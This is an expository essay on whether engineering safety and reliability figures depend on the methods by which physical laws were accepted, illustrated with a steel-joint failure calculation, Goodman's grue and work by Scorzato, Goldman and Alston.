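# Can safety and reliability be assessed without presupposing how the underlying laws were validated?

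## What a safety claim says and what it rests on

Safety engineering studies how bridges, aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and what would make it less likely. Reliability engineering studies how dependably a system does its job. The two fields overlap, but neither contains the other. The textbook chapter *What is System Safety?* gives the example of a car engine that loses power, which is a failure but usually endangers nobody. It also describes a car driven too fast for the weather, which is dangerous even though nothing in the car has failed.

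Engineers in both fields rely on calculations because they can seldom crash a thousand aircraft or wait a century for a bridge to fall. They use laws of nature, such as the law that relates the stretch of a steel bar to the force on it, to predict what will happen to a structure that nobody has yet loaded to breaking point. People accepted those laws on finite evidence. Here, an *accepted law* is a general claim about nature that has passed some *selection method* and that engineers use in calculations. A selection method is the rule or practice by which people accept some hypotheses that fit the data and reject others that fit equally well. Can anyone assess safety or reliability without assuming that the selection method was a good one? If not, do "safe" and "reliable" still mean anything apart from that method? The answers matter for bridges and also for AI systems, where engineers have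 few such laws to use in calculations.

### The words in the definitions

The most general definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, written jointly by two international standards bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk "which is not tolerable".

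Applying these definitions requires prior knowledge. To call a frayed cable a *potential* source of harm, one must know what electric current does to bodies. Estimating the *probability* of that harm requires a record of similar cases or a model, plus some reason to think that the cable resembles them. Whether a risk is *tolerable* also depends on values. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and call for it to be reviewed as technology and knowledge develop. Two identical dams can therefore differ in safety if they are in countries that accept different levels of risk. This dependence on values is fairly uncontroversial. The dependence at issue here is on methods for choosing among hypotheses.

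One passage in the ISO/IEC guide blurs the distinction between what a safety claim says and what it rests on. According to the passage, the public wrongly takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. A hazard that nobody has thought of then cannot make a product unsafe until somebody recognises it, whereas under the formal definition a page earlier it can make the product unsafe today. The guide can therefore be cited both for and against the view that safety is relative to a method of inquiry.

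Other definitions of these terms also require prior knowledge. *Definitions and Terminology*, another textbook chapter on system safety, defines risk as the expected value of harm, an idea that dates to a 1711 paper by Abraham de Moivre, and a hazard as a phenomenon that substantially raises risk. To judge that something raises risk, an analyst has to compare the actual case with one in which the thing is absent, and decide what to hold fixed. The chapter's commentary on causes leaves open whether engineers hold the laws of physics fixed when they make such judgments.

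Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, has two entries for reliability. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines it as a measure: the probability that an item performs as required over a time interval "under given conditions". A second entry, Electropedia's *reliability*, still in preparation, defines it as an ability of the item, which can be measured by that probability among other ways. In both entries, the conditions are aspects that affect reliability, such as stress levels, environment and maintenance. An engineer listing the conditions for a pump will include the temperature and leave out the colour of the casing because she already knows which conditions make a difference, and she did not learn that by testing this pump.

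Much safety evidence now comes from computer models, whose credibility NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines as the quality that elicits belief or trust in their results. V&V 40, a standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), is more demanding. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that credibility under V&V 40 is trust in a model's predictions for one specific use, which engineers have to establish with evidence. They verify that the computer solves the equations correctly, validate the model by comparing its output with measurements, and then assess how close those measurements are to the intended use. For instance, they may validate a model of bone changes around a hip implant on a synthetic bone in a laboratory rig, then apply it to patients whose skeletons vary widely. A test closer to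 the intended use gives more confidence, but only if it is closer in the parameters that matter, and somebody has to know which ones do. NASA's standard also allows engineers to compare a simulation with a theory or a more detailed simulation instead of data.

### A steel joint

A small calculation shows how such knowledge enters a safety figure. Suppose that steel joints of a certain type have a mean strength of 450 megapascals (MPa, a unit of force per area), and that the highest stress a joint meets in service averages 300 MPa. Both quantities vary from joint to joint with a standard deviation of 30 MPa, both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and they vary independently of each other. A joint fails when the load *L* exceeds the strength *S*, so the engineer looks at the margin *M* = *S* − *L*:

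- mean of *M*: 450 − 300 = 150 MPa
- standard deviation of *M*: √(30² + 30²) ≈ 42.4 MPa
- distance from the mean to failure (*M* = 0): 150 / 42.4 ≈ 3.54 standard deviations

About 0.0002 of the area under a normal curve lies further out than that on one side, so the failure probability is about 2 in 10,000 and the reliability about 0.9998. Whether the joint is also safe depends on what would happen if it failed and on what risk people will tolerate.

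The arithmetic is correct, but its result depends on its premises, and the bell curve is among those that affect it most. If the engineer keeps the means, the standard deviations and the independence but assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, the best general guarantee is that the failure probability is at most 1/(1 + 12.5), or about 7 in 100 (Cantelli's inequality). Assuming the bell curve lowers that figure by a factor of more than 300. Tests of ordinary size can hardly check the shape where it matters. A joint is most likely to fail when strength and load meet at around 375 MPa, two and a half standard deviations from each mean, and a batch of thirty test pieces has only about a one in six chance of containing even one that weak.

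The calculation also assumes that load and strength are independent. Suppose that heat from nearby machinery both stresses the joints and softens the steel, so that strong loads tend to fall on weak joints, with a correlation of −0.5. The standard deviation of the margin then rises to 52 MPa and the failure probability to about 2 in 1,000, roughly ten times the original figure. The same problem affects fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to compute the chance of an accident from the chances of component faults. *What is System Safety?* gives the example of a pressure tank with two relief vents, one controlled by a computer and one by a human operator. Both rely on the same pressure sensor, so they are less independent than they look. The chapter also mentions failures that analyses had rated unlikely to happen once in the lifetime of the universe, but which then began to happen regularly.

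Engineers infer the 300 MPa stress rather than observing it directly. They either compute it from weights, wind and geometry, or glue a gauge to the steel, read a strain (the relative stretch) of 0.0015, and multiply it by steel's Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, which is roughly 200,000 MPa. The multiplication applies Hooke's law, by which stress is proportional to strain as long as the strain is small. Engineers rely on this law to apply results from bars in the testing machine to the joint in the structure. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module on simulation, lists Young's modulus and external loading among typical model inputs and notes that all models rely on assumptions and approximations.

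Tests on thirty bars fix the standard deviation of strength only to within about 4 MPa either way, and if the true value were 38 MPa instead of 30, the failure probability would be about 1 in 1,000. Testing more bars would narrow that range, but the calculation would still rely on generalisations that physicists and engineers accepted from a finite set of measurements. These include Hooke's law for steel and the more modest claim that steel made to the same recipe will behave next year as it did this year. NASA distinguishes *aleatory* uncertainty, the inherent variation in a physical system, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. The two standard deviations, each 30 MPa, describe variation among joints. The figure of 2 in 10,000 includes no allowance for the chance that the accepted laws are wrong.

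### Why the data do not choose the law

Suppose that a laboratory has measured the stress in a steel bar at strains ε₁, ε₂, … εₙ, and that every measurement agrees with Hooke's law, σ = *E*ε, where σ is the stress and *E* is Young's modulus. Now consider a rival:

σ = *E*ε + *c*(ε − ε₁)(ε − ε₂)…(ε − εₙ)

At each strain that the laboratory has tested, one of the brackets is zero and the extra term vanishes. The rival therefore fits the data exactly as well as Hooke's law does, whatever the value of *c*. At any strain that the laboratory has not tested, a suitable *c* yields any stress one likes. Another measurement will eliminate nearly all of these rivals, and a new family with one more bracket takes their place. Rivals can also differ over time. The hypothesis that steel obeys Hooke's law until the end of next year and then loses half its stiffness fits every measurement so far. Philosophers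 call this situation *underdetermination*: any finite body of data fits many hypotheses that disagree about unobserved cases. (Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" is the best-known illustration.)

The measurements on the bar alone did not exclude such rivals. Engineers ignore them for decent reasons, since they are needlessly complicated and clash with what physicists know about the forces between atoms. But a preference for simple hypotheses is part of a selection method, and physicists accepted the theory of atomic forces by the same sort of method.

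David Hume raised a more general difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument. If every joint of this type has so far held at 300 MPa, an engineer may infer that the next one will hold. But the next joint could break without contradicting that record. To prove that it will hold, the engineer would need a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish this premise, because a change in the course of nature is conceivable. Arguing for it from experience would be circular, because anyone who concludes that nature will stay uniform from the fact that it has been uniform so far already assumes that the future resembles the past. Claiming only that the joint will *probably* hold does not avoid the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The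 Problem of Induction* explains, the laws of probability have no more empirical content than deductive logic, so a probable link between past and future also needs support.

Hume attributed such inferences to habit and did not advise anyone to stop drawing them. In the same book, he offered eight rules for judging causes and effects. Hardly anybody treated his argument as a special problem about induction, the inference from observed to unobserved cases, until the twentieth century. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad called it a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic. The argument casts doubt on whether the engineer could defend her figure for the joint's strength to someone who does not already grant that tests on some steel are evidence about other steel, but it gives no reason to think the joint is weaker than she calculated.

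### Two kinds of circle

Her natural defence is the track record. People have selected laws in much this way for centuries, and structures designed with those laws have mostly stood up, so the method is reliable, meaning that it tends to yield true or accurate conclusions where people use it. This defence could be called circular, and in 1953 Richard Braithwaite, a British philosopher of science, distinguished two things that charge could mean. An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is among its premises, as when somebody "proves" that all steel obeys Hooke's law from premises that include that very statement. Such an argument gives no one a reason to believe its conclusion. An argument is *rule-circular* if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. The track-record defence is rule-circular. Its premises are past successes and don't include the reliability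 of the method, but the step from past successes to future ones is itself an induction.

Rule-circularity looks less damaging, and the usual complaint is that bad rules can be defended in the same way. A *counter-inductivist*, who expects the future to reverse the past, can argue that because counter-induction has nearly always failed, it will work next time. This argument is no more circular than the engineer's, yet it supports an absurd rule. The reply in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people may use rule-circular arguments only for practices that they have no specific reason to doubt, and counter-induction has led to many false conclusions. Memory is in a similar position to induction, since anyone who tests her memory has to remember the results. The reply seems sound, but it will not persuade the counter-inductivist, who does not count past failures as a sign of future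 ones, and philosophers disagree about whether a defence of induction has to persuade him.

### Being reliable, assessing it, justifying the method

What reliability is, how people assess it, and what they must have justified before they assess it are separate questions that are easily confused. Holloway and Johnson's *Towards a Comprehensive Consideration of Epistemic Questions in Software System Safety* begins with two questions, "Is the system safe?" and "Do we think the system is safe?" We can think a safe system is unsafe, or an unsafe system is safe. A joint with a hidden crack is weak even if it has passed its tests. Engineers assess the joint using tests, service records and calculations, which they may set out in an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Any of these can mislead them.

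So a proof that nobody can *assess* reliability without a selection method would not show that reliability itself is relative to that method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to elementary arithmetic, where logicians have proved that no method can sort all the truths from the falsehoods, yet the difference between the two is perfectly clear. But the same article adds that if Hume was right that causal necessity is a projection of the mind, his argument may go beyond the problem of telling reliable inductions from unreliable ones and imply that there is no objective difference between them.

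An assessor who calculates the strength of a joint relies on Hooke's law, and therefore on the method by which people accepted it. Relying on that method is different from having shown that it is a good one. If she must justify the method before she starts, and Hume was right that induction cannot be justified, then nobody has ever properly assessed the safety of a bridge. If relying on it is enough, then every safety assessment can go ahead even though it depends on a method for selecting laws.

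The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that the demand for a justification of induction is confused. On his account, being rational about matters of fact simply means proportioning belief to the strength of the evidence, so it makes no sense to ask whether induction is rational. He distinguished this from the claim that induction will go on *succeeding*, which is a factual claim about the universe and could turn out false. So even if an engineer has reasoned as well as anyone could, the steel joints may still break far more often than 2 times in 10,000, because Strawson's argument concerns only how the engineer reasoned.

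## The view that safety and reliability exist only relative to a way of choosing hypotheses

An engineer who admits that her steel joints might fail more often than 2 times in 10,000 still treats that figure as a claim about the joints. A more radical view holds that the figure has no meaning apart from the method by which people chose the laws in the calculation. The view has two parts:

1. Every safety or reliability figure is conditional on a selection method. The joint has a reliability of 0.9998 *given* the laws that physicists and engineers accepted, and somebody who chose among hypotheses differently could get another figure from the same test results.
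2. Nobody can state the selection method's own reliability in those terms. To score the method, one would need a set of cases, a standard of truth for each case and a measure of the harm that errors do, and the method itself supplies all of these.

No single text sets out both parts of this view. Philosophers and physicists have argued for pieces of it, mostly for other purposes, and the full version given here is a reconstruction.

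An example makes the second part clearer. An engineer measures the reliability of a pump by running many pumps and counting the failures. Suppose somebody assesses the selection method in the same way. She lists 200 laws that engineers accepted a century ago, finds that 190 still stand, and reports a reliability of 95 percent. To draw up the list, she had to decide whether Hooke's law for steel and Hooke's law for copper are one law or two. "Still stand" means that today's physicists, who use much the same method, still accept them. To weight the ten mistakes by the harm they did, she would need other accepted laws to work out how each wrong law affected the structures people built with it.

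### A law with a date in it

The standard illustration of the first part is "grue", a word that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up in his mid-1950s book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. The web page *Goodman's original definition of grue* quotes his definition, in which "grue" applies to "all things examined before t just in case they are green" and to other things just in case they are blue. Let *t* be a future date. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the second implies that every emerald first examined after *t* is blue.

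In Goodman's version no stone changes colour. In a common variant, grue things are green until *t* and blue afterwards, and this variant carries over easily to steel. Let *t* be midnight at the end of next year. The ordinary law puts the mean strength of the joints at 450 MPa, whatever the date. A rival law puts it at 450 MPa until midnight and at 330 MPa from then on. If the load and both standard deviations stay as they were, the rival gives these figures for the period after midnight:

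- mean of the margin: 330 − 300 = 30 MPa
- standard deviation of the margin: 42.4 MPa, as before
- distance from the mean to failure: 30 / 42.4 ≈ 0.71 standard deviations

The failure probability is now about 0.24, more than a thousand times the original figure, even though both laws fit every bar ever broken in a testing machine.

Goodman argued that what counts as a change depends on one's vocabulary, so we cannot prefer the ordinary law just because the rival brings in a change. We can define the "grength" of a joint as its strength before midnight and its strength plus 120 MPa after midnight. Mean grength then stays at 450 MPa under the rival law but jumps from 450 to 570 MPa at midnight under the ordinary law. People who had grown up measuring grength would find *strength* the odd notion, since they would have to define it as grength before midnight and grength minus 120 MPa afterwards.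 The rule "expect things to go on as they have" therefore leads to a failure probability of 0.0002 when applied to strength and 0.24 when applied to grength.

Hume asked why anyone should expect a regularity to continue. Goodman added the problem of which regularity to expect, since the same observations exhibit many. The test results and the arithmetic therefore do not determine the engineer's figure. She also needs a reason to calculate with strength rather than grength, and any reason she gives will be part of a selection method. It doesn't follow that the two laws are equally good, or that anyone should act on the grength law by strengthening the joints before New Year.

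### What an error margin assumes

Engineers usually report a figure with an error margin, which they might widen to allow for the possibility that a law is wrong. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that error margins depend on assumptions too. He starts from physicists' distinction between *statistical* uncertainty, whose source has a known distribution, and *systematic* uncertainty, whose source does not. With thirty test bars, the engineer knows the standard deviation of strength to within about 4 MPa, and that uncertainty is statistical as long as strengths follow a bell curve. Her doubt about the bell curve itself is systematic, and she can quantify it only by making a further assumption, such as a list of other curves that the strengths might follow. Scorzato therefore asks "which assumptions are acceptable to assess our model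 assumptions?"

She cannot avoid the problem by allowing for every possible model. Because of underdetermination, which Scorzato invokes here, an error margin covering every model that fits the data would run from a failure probability of 0 to 1. She also cannot rely only on assumptions that people have already tested, because no amount of testing can settle the matter. Physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before finding that they do not always hold.

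Statisticians who follow Thomas Bayes start with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before the data come in, and then update it. Theorems guarantee that under certain conditions the data will eventually swamp the prior. Scorzato objects that these theorems hold the model fixed while the data pile up, whereas in practice researchers can often invent new models faster than they can collect data. For the two laws of steel, more data before midnight would not help at all. Both laws give every measurement so far the same probability, so Bayes's theorem reduces to

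P(ordinary law | data) / P(rival law | data) = P(ordinary law) / P(rival law)

and the engineer ends with exactly the preference she started with. Statisticians who avoid priors are no better off, since their error estimates hold only if the model is roughly right.

*Finally, a paper on the philosophy of error analysis in ML*, a review on the blog of HLRS, the high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart, praises Scorzato for insisting on this point. It also discusses a technique he had passed over, cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest. Cross-validation requires that all the cases come independently from one distribution, although it looks almost free of assumptions. If the rival law of steel is true, bars broken after midnight come from a different distribution, and no split of this year's bars would reveal it.

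The bell curve raises the same difficulty in a form that engineers do meet, because thirty bars can hardly check it where it matters. Nobody designs bridges around the rival law, but a wrong answer here has no feature as obviously silly as a date to identify it. Scorzato's argument therefore does not depend on exotic examples.

Scorzato does not conclude that one assumption is as good as another. He holds that nobody can assess how reliable such assumptions are, and he proposes to judge them by their simplicity instead. The first version of the paper called simplicity "the only surrogate that we can access"; the later version calls it, more cautiously, the most relevant one that scientists use. (By that standard deep neural networks do badly, and he concludes that their complexity hinders any estimate of their reliability.)

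### Counting assumptions

Preferring the simpler law would dispose of the steel that weakens at midnight, if people could agree on which law is simpler. Einstein described the aim of science as covering the most facts with the fewest hypotheses. But Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, explains why counting hypotheses does not work. Take two statements from the joint calculation, Hooke's law (σ − *E*ε = 0) and the definition of the margin (*M* − *S* + *L* = 0), and define a new quantity:

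Ξ = (σ − *E*ε)² + (*M* − *S* + *L*)²

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the single equation Ξ = 0 has the same content as the two statements together. Anyone can do the same with all of physics, or with all of physics plus the rival law of steel, so that every theory consists of one very short hypothesis. Grength is a small example of the same trick, because its definition hides the date.

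Scorzato's solution appeals to what people can measure. He postulates that a single direct measurement always yields a central value and a *convex* region of error around it, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it. A thermometer may show 20 ± 1 degrees, but never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose a laboratory breaks a bar at about midnight on the changeover date. The machine gives a strength of 450 ± 10 MPa, and the laboratory's clock may be off by a minute. The bar's grength is then either between 440 and 460 MPa or between 560 and 580 MPa. This region is not convex, so by Scorzato's postulate the laboratory did not measure grength directly, but calculated it from measurements of strength and time.

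A grength enthusiast could try to build a grength meter, but each of her options has a drawback. She could report one wide range, from 440 to 580 MPa, but her theory would then be less accurate than the ordinary one. She could report only one of the two narrow ranges, but she would be claiming more precision than she has. Or she could postulate new physics and a new measurable quantity, but this would make her theory longer. Scorzato took the convexity requirement from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who had applied it to all natural properties, and restricted it to direct measurements.

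With this restriction in place he can define simplicity. A model *M* comes with a set of assumptions *P*(*M*), which must include a list of the quantities that people can measure directly and how precisely. Two formulations of a model are equivalent (≡) only if they are logically equivalent and also allow the same measurements with the same precision. The *epistemic complexity* of the model is the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation, in any language:

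C(*M*) = min over all *M*′ ≡ *M* of length[*P*(*M*′)]

In general, Ξ = 0 does not qualify as an equivalent formulation, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with the required precision. Scientists should then prefer model A to model B if A is no more complex and no less accurate than B, and is clearly simpler or more accurate. The rival law of steel is exactly as accurate as the ordinary law so far, but it needs a date and a second strength. Scorzato says that a single extra assumption seldom decides a scientific dispute, but that it can when it is the only difference between two models, as it is here.

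In *The oxidative phosophorylation controversy in the light of epistemic complexity*, Scorzato applies his rule to a real, messier dispute among biochemists about how cells use energy from respiration to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. In 1953 E. C. Slater proposed that an unknown chemical intermediate stored the energy. In 1961 Peter Mitchell proposed instead that cells pump protons across a membrane and use the resulting gradient, with no intermediate. Between 1956 and 1972 researchers published at least seventeen claims to have isolated the intermediate. None held up, and after each failure Slater's side had to assume something more about why it was so hard to find. In 1974 Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius made ATP in artificial vesicles that contained a light-driven proton pump from bacteria but no respiratory enzymes that could have produced an intermediate.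 To save Slater's hypothesis, its defenders would have had to add Mitchell's mechanism to it, along with a reason why that mechanism hardly operates in real cells.

The case makes the rule look plausible, but it also shows how roughly people have to apply it. Scorzato grades the assumptions only as small or medium, and defends this by saying that scientists define quantities precisely but estimate them approximately. The biochemists could also design experiments that made one hypothesis harder and harder to maintain, while the engineer has no experiment that could do the same to the rival law of steel before midnight.

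The HLRS review raises the more basic worry that critics might find Scorzato's 2024 condition on measurable quantities close to circular. The condition was that such a quantity cannot take clearly different values for data that people cannot tell apart. Requiring convex error regions is better motivated, because it matches how laboratories report results. Still, the case against the grength meter relies on what instruments people can build, which they know from accepted physics. Scorzato grants that a claim about what is measurable is itself one of a model's assumptions, which scientists can test only together with the others. His rule is therefore a precise method for choosing hypotheses, but it does not remove the need for such a method.

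He also refuses to defend the rule by saying that simpler laws are more likely to succeed in future, because that would reopen Hume's problem, which he does not expect anybody to solve. He treats simplicity as a working assumption and asks whether it reproduces the choices on which scientists broadly agree. Goodman was similarly relaxed about justification. According to Burke, in *Qualities, Universals, Kinds, and the New Riddle of Induction*, he thought that people can no more justify induction without using induction than deduction without using deduction, and that they should not ask for anything better. This is a reasonable position for a philosopher who wants to describe science, but the engineer most wants to know whether the joints will hold in January. Scorzato's rule gives her grounds to reject the figure of 0.24, but no reason to believe that the joints will hold.

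### The probability of a law

To avoid choosing a law, she would have to average the failure probabilities across all the laws, which requires knowing how probable each law is. Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, explain why this fails. They ask how probable Newton's law of gravitation was, given the facts in the first edition of his *Principia*. Answering this requires a complete list of mutually exclusive alternatives whose probabilities add up to 1. Without such a list, there is no scale for judging whether a probability of 0.75 is high or low.

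Podobnik and Živko try to list the alternatives to Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The list might start with laws in which it weakens with the first power, the third power, and so on through the whole numbers. But nothing justifies stopping at whole numbers, so the list should include every real number as a power. Nothing justifies including only powers either, so exponential laws and endless other families belong on it too. Podobnik and Živko conclude that no well-defined class of alternatives exists, and that the probability of a general law is therefore undefined. The same problem arises with steel. A list that includes a drop in strength to 330 MPa at the end of next year should also include drops to other strengths on other dates, gradual declines, and declines that depend on temperature or the phase of the moon.

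One could complete the list of hypotheses by adding "or something else", so that the probabilities add up to 1. But "something else" implies no particular probability for any measurement result, so no result could change the probability of "something else" by a definite amount. One could also work with a short list, as scientists often do. The resulting average is usable, but it is conditional on the list, and choosing the list requires a selection method.

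Podobnik and Živko do not think this makes all laws equal. People can reasonably trust one hypothesis more than another if observations contradict the other, or if the first yields more predictions or makes the data more likely. But the rival law of steel matches the ordinary law on all three counts until midnight. They end with the philosopher Karl Popper's image of a building on piles in a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles deeper when the piles seem firm enough to carry the structure for now.

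### From assessment to definition

These arguments make a good case that an engineer can *assess* the reliability of the joints only by using a selection method. The radical view makes the stronger claim that reliability is *defined* only relative to such a method. To get from the first claim to the second, its defenders need an extra premise, such as that a quantity is nothing more than the procedure people use to find it.

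Scorzato's work is a counterexample to that premise. He defines epistemic complexity as a minimum over all equivalent formulations, including those nobody has thought of, but estimates it from the formulations scientists use. If complexity were just the estimate, there would be no shorter formulation to discover.

The premise also makes it hard to understand how people can disagree. Suppose that one engineer accepts the ordinary law and another accepts the rival, and that in January they test 1,000 new joints at their highest service loads. The first expects no failures, or perhaps one, and the second expects about 240. If each meant only that the prediction holds relative to their own way of choosing laws, they would not be contradicting each other, and no test result could count against either. But 240 broken joints would count against the first engineer, which is one reason realists hold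 that reliability is a fact about the joints, however anyone assesses it.

A better argument for the radical view starts from the word "probability". The standard definitions make reliability a probability but don't specify what a probability is. Podobnik and Živko treat it as a degree of reasonable belief given some information *I*, written P(*A* | *I*). On this account, "the probability that the joint fails" is incomplete, like "to the left", until someone specifies the information, which in the engineer's case includes the accepted laws. The figures 0.0002 and 0.24 can then both be correct, each given its own *I*. If a probability is instead the proportion of joints that would fail in the long run, or a physical tendency of the joints to fail, at most one of the two figures is correct. Whether reliability is relative by definition therefore depends on an old dispute about what probability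 is, and the fact that assessors need laws doesn't settle that dispute.

Even on the first account, the reliability figure is relative to information, not to a method of choosing hypotheses. Two engineers who came to accept the same laws by different methods would calculate the same reliability. Podobnik and Živko also require anyone who assigns a probability to specify how experience could refute it, and they show that, for the problems their theory covers, its probabilities match long-run frequencies if the model is right. The case that safety is relative by definition is slightly stronger, but only if one follows the ISO/IEC guide's remark about recognised hazards rather than its formal definition.

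### Scoring the method

The second part of the view is that nobody can even state how reliable the selection method is. One could try to state it like this: "Of the laws that engineers adopt by this method in the next century, at least 99 in 100 will predict stresses within 5 percent of the true values in the structures engineers use them for." This sentence is easy to understand and could turn out to be false. So the difficulty of measuring the method's reliability is not enough to show that its reliability has no meaning.

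The scoring depends only partly on the method. The set of cases is largely a matter of convention, and one could fix it in advance, for instance by taking every formula in a particular design code. Harm also depends only partly on the method, since a bridge collapse kills people whatever view of induction one holds, but an investigator needs accepted laws to blame the collapse on a wrong formula. The standard of truth is the most serious problem, because an engineer needs Hooke's law as well as a strain gauge to find the "true" stress in a beam, and no one will ever observe most of the cases that a general law covers.

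A defender of the radical view might instead argue from the regress that, since reliability is a probability and the probability of a general law is undefined, the reliability of a method for accepting laws must also be undefined. This argument is stronger than the complaint about circularity, but it confuses two quantities. We need a list of all of a law's rivals to define the probability that it is true, but only a list of the accepted laws to define the proportion of them that are accurate where engineers use them.

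The method of choosing hypotheses can also show that its own earlier results were wrong. Physicists accepted Newton's laws by ordinary scientific standards, and later used much the same standards to find that the laws fail at very high speeds. This could not have happened if the method set its own standard of truth in a way that guaranteed success.

The method's users cannot show that it scores well in a way that would persuade someone who chooses laws differently. An engineer might, for example, always prefer laws that change at midnight at the end of next year. Her laws and the ordinary ones have made identical predictions up to now, so the two methods have identical track records. Anyone who takes that record as a reason to expect the ordinary method to do better after that date is already extrapolating in the ordinary way, so the argument is rule-circular. Scorzato avoids this circularity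 by asking instead whether his rule matches the consensus of scientists on undisputed choices between scientific models. But a high score on that test would mean only that his rule describes how scientists choose, and the consensus could be wrong about the steel.

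## The view that reliability is a fact, however it is assessed

In January, a count of broken joints would show which of the two engineers was wrong about the steel, and neither woman's way of choosing laws could alter the count. Many philosophers think of reliability in general this way. How often a pump fails does not depend on what anyone believes about pumps. Likewise, a method for choosing laws leads its users to accurate laws often or seldom, whether or not anyone has checked. A theory of justification is *externalist* if it allows such facts to justify a belief even when the believer cannot tell that they hold. If some theory of this kind is right, an engineer can properly assess a bridge without first defending the method she used to choose her laws.

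### Justified without being able to show it

The best-known externalist theory is *process reliabilism*. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman 1979) proposes that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the process that produced it is. Goldman based this on the observation that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, many of them false, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs, most of them true. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

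Reasoning needs separate treatment, since even excellent reasoning yields falsehoods when it starts from them. Goldman calls a process *conditionally reliable* if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. His basic theory then has three clauses:

1. A belief is justified if it results directly from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs.
2. A belief is justified if it results from a conditionally reliable process working on beliefs that are themselves justified.
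3. No other beliefs are justified.

Suppose that an engineer reads a strain off a gauge and uses Hooke's law to work out the stress. If her eyesight is reliable, if physicists reached Hooke's law from good measurements by a conditionally reliable method, and if her textbooks passed it on faithfully, then her belief about the stress is justified. Nobody has to have shown that the physicists' method was reliable. Goldman points out that people often remember a fact long after forgetting the evidence for it, and that they can still be justified in believing it even though they could not defend it. Many engineers are probably in this position with Hooke's law. (Philosophers of computing have since adapted the idea to simulations and machine learning, under the name *computational reliabilism*.)

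Goldman added that a belief is unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have made her give it up, such as thinking properly about evidence she already has. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, lie and tell him the memories are false. Jones isn't justified in trusting his memories as if his parents had said nothing. An engineer who ignores credible reports of cracks in the same steel is in the same position, even if the reports turn out to be wrong.

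One of Goldman's own examples gives some support to the radical view. Suppose that a benevolent demon, lazy until now, is about to start making people's wishes come true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable in the long run, yet few people would call today's wishful beliefs justified. Goldman responds that we call beliefs justified when we believe that the processes producing them are reliable. Our use of the word "justified" therefore depends on which methods we accept. But Goldman adds that we may be mistaken about which processes are reliable, and this makes sense only if their reliability does not depend on what we accept.

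### Using induction to defend induction

Somebody who wants to show that induction is reliable has only its record to offer. Max Black argued in 1958 that the record is enough, and James Van Cleve and David Papineau later defended similar arguments. Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can set out the reasoning like this:

1. In a wide variety of conditions, most inductions from true premises have led to true conclusions.
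2. The rule of induction is: when most examined cases of some kind have had a feature, in a wide variety of conditions, expect the next case to have it.
3. By this rule, expect the next induction from true premises to lead to a true conclusion.
4. The same goes for later inductions, so the rule is reliable.

The argument is only rule-circular, since step 2 states the rule but not that the rule is reliable. Van Cleve and Papineau could also appeal to reliabilism. If the rule is in fact conditionally reliable, and the reasoner is justified in believing step 1, she is justified in believing step 4.

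Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined this kind of argument using perception as his example. Someone collects a large sample of perceptual beliefs, such as a friend's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and finds that 97 percent of them are true. She had to use perception to check them, because even if she had set up a camera, someone would have had to look at the photographs. In accepting her premises, she acts as if perception were reliable, although that claim is not one of them. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. He calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source, and he thinks that perception, memory and inductive reasoning are probably basic.

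Epistemic circularity would ruin the argument if a person who sees a goldfinch had to be justified in trusting perception before she could be justified in believing that the goldfinch was there. Alston denies that she must. If she needed a justified belief that seeing is reliable, as well as seeing the goldfinch, then by the same reasoning she would need a further justified belief that this combination is reliable, and so on without end. At some point it must be enough that a condition holds, whether or not anyone has shown that it makes beliefs reliable, and Alston sees no reason why seeing the goldfinch cannot be that condition. The same argument counts against the claim that an engineer must justify her selection method before she may use it.

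Alston adds that such an argument cannot move somebody who truly rejects perception, because she will reject the premises too. It can only take a person from relying on perception in practice to accepting explicitly that it is reliable. It also cannot satisfy someone who wants to *show* that every premise she uses is justified. To do that, she would need a principle about when perceptual beliefs are justified, and on Alston's account such a principle holds only if perception is reliable. Her premises would then include the conclusion, which would make the argument premise-circular after all. People can therefore be justified in believing that a basic source is reliable, but they cannot fully show that they are.

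### The counter-inductivist's copy

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, objected that a counter-inductivist can copy Black's argument step by step, arguing from his rule's past failures to its future success. Neither argument persuades the other side.

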